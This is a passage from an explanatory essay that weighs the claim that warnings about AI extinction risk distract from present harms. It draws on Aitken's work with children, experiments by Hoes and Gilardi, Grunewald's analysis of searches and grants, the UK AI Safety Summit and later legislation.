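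Aitken thinks regulation sets only a minimum, so the industry's culture has to change as well. She thought the boom in generative AI had brought back the habit of moving fast and breaking things, and she advised businesses to resist the fear of missing out and work more slowly. Those who called in March 2023 for a six-month pause also wanted companies to slow down, though for a different reason. Aitken wants companies to be open about how they build and use AI, and to answer for the harm it does.

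Aitken thinks that talking early with affected communities would let developers anticipate harms instead of only discovering them after release. In Arkansas, for example, any carer could have explained beforehand what happens when nobody turns a person in bed.

Aitken sees promise in AI for monitoring the environment and, if its designers are responsible and inclusive, for medical diagnosis. She is excited by smaller AI used by charities and community groups. They could use it to identify local plants and animals from photographs, or to turn complicated information about their area into evidence for better services.

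### Asking children

Her research on children puts this advice into practice, and it began before ChatGPT. Children's Parliament (2026), a Scottish children's rights charity, says it began talking with Aitken and her colleague Morgan Briggs in autumn 2021. The charity and the Alan Turing Institute worked with 87 children aged 7 to 11 from schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and Stirling for the institute's report, *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023). The report came out on 17 May 2023, thirteen days before the extinction statement.

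The LEGO Group funded the 2025 study she described on Rhode Island PBS, and Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues (2025) wrote up the surveys. In November 2024 the polling company YouGov questioned 780 children and their parents, and weighted the answers to match the UK's children by age and gender. Use of generative AI was far more common among children at private schools (52%) than at state schools (18%). Among the children who used it, 39% of those with additional learning needs had asked it for advice on something personal, compared with 16% of the others. Only about 170 of the children had used generative AI, so that comparison rests on small groups.

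The workshops took place in Dundee and Edinburgh in autumn 2024, according to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*. Forty children from state schools, aged 9 to 11, took part. They used generative AI or art materials for creative tasks about their own identities, and discussed how people should develop the technology. AI's environmental impact bothered them a great deal, and many of their proposals were about reducing it. Simple prompts occasionally produced inappropriate content, which the adults kept from the children.

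Many of the children were new to generative AI, so the workshops had to explain it before asking what they thought, and the explanation may have influenced their answers. Forty children are also too few to show how common a concern is, although they can point out problems developers missed. The researchers recommend that developers involve children even when a tool is meant for adults, because pre-teens use those tools anyway.

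## Does attention to extinction risk take attention from present harms?

Few of the people who made the distraction claim in 2023 offered evidence for it. The claim is true only if present harms receive less attention or money than they would have if nobody had warned about extinction. Governments neglect discrimination, but they might have done so anyway, so their neglect doesn't establish the claim. Nor does the fact that they still pass laws about present harms refute it.

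Attention to extinction risk could in principle either reduce or increase attention to present harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström contrasts two possibilities. Total attention may be fixed, so that AI safety can gain only what AI ethics loses, or it may grow because alarm about one danger makes people take AI more seriously in general. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. If extinction stories rise to 60 and the total stays at 100, coverage of present harms falls by half. If the total rises to 160, present harms get 100 articles, although their share drops from 80% to about 63%. Some disagreements about distraction may arise because one side looks at shares and the other at totals.

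The claim that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms has three versions: individuals worry less about those harms, public debate covers them less, and governments and funders do less about them. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Whether people worry less

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument as it applies to individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

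One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

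The extinction headlines increased fear of extinction. They raised AI's rated capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
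| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses at once makes some chance findings likely.

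The experiments came closest to finding a distraction in May, with a drop of 0.42 that just missed statistical significance. The drop was in ratings of how much present harms would matter if they occurred, which is close to what Aitken fears people will overlook. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and the June figures imply that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants also continued to rate AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as more likely.

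Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich that suggests the same thing. In it, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems.

So the argument looks weak as a claim about individuals, at least in the short run. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper goes a bit further than their data, though, because they measured opinions straight after a single reading, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of extinction headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor who puts an extinction story on the front page has to leave another story off it. Hoes was more cautious in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

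### Public debate and money

Richards and his co-authors offered a mechanism for the version about public debate. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can draw a whole society's attention. That is plausible, but extinction stories might displace stories about unrelated subjects, such as football, rather than stories about present harms.

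Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, looked for evidence for the distraction claim at the end of 2023. He is one of the few critics to answer Aitken by name, and quotes her *New Scientist* piece as an example of the claim. He examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of prominent AI ethics advocates, and grants to organisations that work on present harms. He also considered the parallel with environmentalism, where he suspected that people who care only about local harms do grumble that climate change takes all the attention.

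His search data cover 14 topics, including "algorithmic bias", five AI ethics advocates and five organisations. Search interest in 11 of them was higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge of extinction coverage. Interest fell for the other three, including the Alan Turing Institute, where Aitken works.

Interest in all AI topics was growing, so Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. For most topics, including the Turing Institute, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

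The model is accurate only if nothing else influences both kinds of search. Grunewald says this assumption is false and calls the evidence weak. For example, a newspaper interview in which a critic attacks the extinction statement would increase searches for both the critic and extinction on the same day. Several advocates, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, who were attacking the extinction story, gained Twitter followers faster that spring. This attention might not have gone to the harms they wanted people to discuss.

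Grants announced in 2023 count against a sudden collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so these figures could not have shown a slow change in priorities.

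Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit* cites an analysis by the group Rootcause of around 1,000 media articles about AI. It found that journalists quoted companies far more than anybody else, and that no civil society voice was among the 25 people and organisations quoted most. This fits Aitken's complaint about who dominates the discussion, but it isn't evidence that extinction talk is responsible, since business reporters quote companies about most products.

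Extinction may also attract little public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, while existential risk came last of six themes. The researchers also found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low since 2023, despite the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT.

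Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because it works better. Their test may not predict what people would do, since choosing a message in a survey is different from writing to a politician. Still, if extinction warnings barely interest the public, they can't be taking much attention from anything else. The recommendation might even bother Aitken for a different reason, because it uses present harms partly to win support for rules meant for something else.

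### How the effect on governments is supposed to work

Ministers and officials have limited time, and a warning that never caught on with the public could still fill their diaries. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in premises, drawing on the versions in the press and on blogs. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

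1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

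For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy discussions, as they are in many industries, although tobacco and energy executives usually gained their influence while playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google's head, for instance, called the company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

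They also doubt premise 2, because regulating today's systems may reduce existential risk as well. But they concede that there may be some distraction, since somebody has to decide which work to pay for, and work on present harms won't always reduce existential risk. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data would help with discrimination but might do nothing to stop a far more capable system from escaping human control.

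Their analysis shows how many causal steps the argument needs. However, a defender of Aitken could rely on just one of the four effects, and that might be enough. Their evidence that attention to present harms did not fall comes largely from Grunewald, so it adds little independent support. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

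### The UK's AI Safety Summit

The UK government announced its summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. Aitken complained that the announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, quoted only technology companies. She was right, except that it also quoted the prime minister. The other people quoted came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI firm. The government also cited the experts' warning of the week before, which is a direct link between the statement and the government's agenda.

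Other motives are just as visible in the same announcement, though. It covers Palantir's new European headquarters in Britain, the size of the British AI industry and the freedom to act quickly outside the EU. Rachel Coldicutt, who organised an alternative forum for campaigners, also made Aitken's complaint about the five companies. But Coldicutt (2023), in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, expected the summit to be mostly about geopolitics and attracting big business to the UK.

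The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains why the organisers chose to concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber-attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They wrote that this was "not to minimise" bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national policies could handle better. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do the work, since a country can fix its own benefits system without the international cooperation needed to contain an engineered virus.

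At Bletchley Park that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. But the misuse session included cyber-attacks, which were already harming people, so the split was less lopsided than it looks. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the loss-of-control session concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that they could not rule it out for future models.

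The summit's society session closely matched Aitken's concerns. Its participants called the dangers to democracy, civil rights and fairness "an existential threat", and they urged governments to put a wide range of citizens, including young people, on advisory boards. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that the organisers saw bias and discrimination as dimensions of safety. The UK government's list of attendees includes the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute itself. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes talk of doom as dominating some of the discussions, "but by no means all".

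Critics thought these places were too few and came too late. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), an open letter from campaigners to the prime minister, complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities AI affects most. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, also made the distraction argument, telling Computer Weekly that the emphasis on the most advanced models ignored a huge number of everyday risks.

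### What governments did next

If talk of extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda, those harms should have regained attention as governments lost interest in extinction. The UK is the best test case because it set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

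Extinction hardly featured in Kyle's reasons for the new name. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it reflected work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse and, on the same day, an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute, a US group that works on present harms, saw a turn towards defence and national security. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* discusses the change alongside that month's Paris summit, where politicians complained about red tape and committed hundreds of billions to AI.

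Concern for security and economic growth therefore explains the exclusion of bias better than concern about extinction does. Fraud and child abuse are also present harms, so the government was choosing among present harms. Yet the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the decisions of 2023, which talk of extinction had influenced, had already given bias a minor place in the institute's work, and Kyle had little to remove.

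In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of risk in the name of American leadership in AI.

California's legislature worked on both as well. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. He worried that the bill would burden the state's AI companies and thought it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans. Within two weeks he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for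 users who talk about suicide. New York has legislated on both subjects too. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent.

Legislators passed the laws on deepfakes and chatbots after scandals and lawsuits by bereaved families, while extinction warnings were still common. That doesn't fit a simple trade-off between attention to extinction risk and attention to present harms. But these laws do little for people whose benefits an algorithm has cut. Legislators seem to have responded to harms with identifiable victims and frightened parents, which may explain why they neglected opaque decision systems better than warnings about superintelligence do.

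The United Nations discussed both kinds of risk within weeks. On 6 October 2026, soon after Altman's warning to the Security Council, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany calls it the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. It covers discrimination, privacy, labour standards, the environment and children, which is close to Aitken's list. Shany thinks it falls short in several ways, and council resolutions don't bind governments. But its adoption shows that diplomats could still agree on present harms despite that year's alarm about rogue AI.

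### Institutions and agendas

Aitken can reasonably reply that much of this evidence doesn't address her point. She was worried that conversations were being redirected, which affects who gets invited, what counts as the problem and what kind of expertise a government buys. Hoes and Gilardi asked members of the public how worried they were. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments count against a distraction effect on individuals, but leave open whether there are effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. All four effects in Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction also concern institutions or public discussion.

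The summit's scope is her best example. The organisers limited it to the most capable general models and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. This excluded programs like the one that cut home care in Arkansas, however much damage they did, and it could happen without anyone caring less about disabled people. Once a government has defined the problem as "frontier AI", it hires people who can test frontier models, and they are not well placed to investigate a welfare office.

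Her case is harder to make about money. In June 2023 the government described its £100 million AI taskforce as helping to "build and adopt" safe AI. By October, Computer Weekly was reporting that it focused particularly on systems that threaten public safety and global security. The risk work seems to have displaced industrial policy rather than work on discrimination. There is no sign that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to regulators.

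A UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee agreed with Aitken about distraction, but its list of near-term security risks did not include bias. It listed cyber-attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

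Häggström, who mostly sympathises with AI safety, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking its attention. People in AI ethics may be less tolerant, but the same pattern would appear if they were losing the competition for ministers' time, since the winning side would have nothing to complain about. He thinks the conflict makes sense only if one also considers the accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. In 2025, governments weakened protections against both kinds of risk because they wanted growth, which supports his view.

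Häggström and Grunewald both conclude that the size of the risks matters more than the distraction. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction instead of discrimination wastes that time if AI cannot cause extinction, as Aitken believed in 2023, but may not if extinction is merely unlikely. Grunewald came to regard the argument about distraction as unimportant because people who agreed about the risks would have little left to argue about, while people who disagree about them are unlikely to settle how much attention each deserves.
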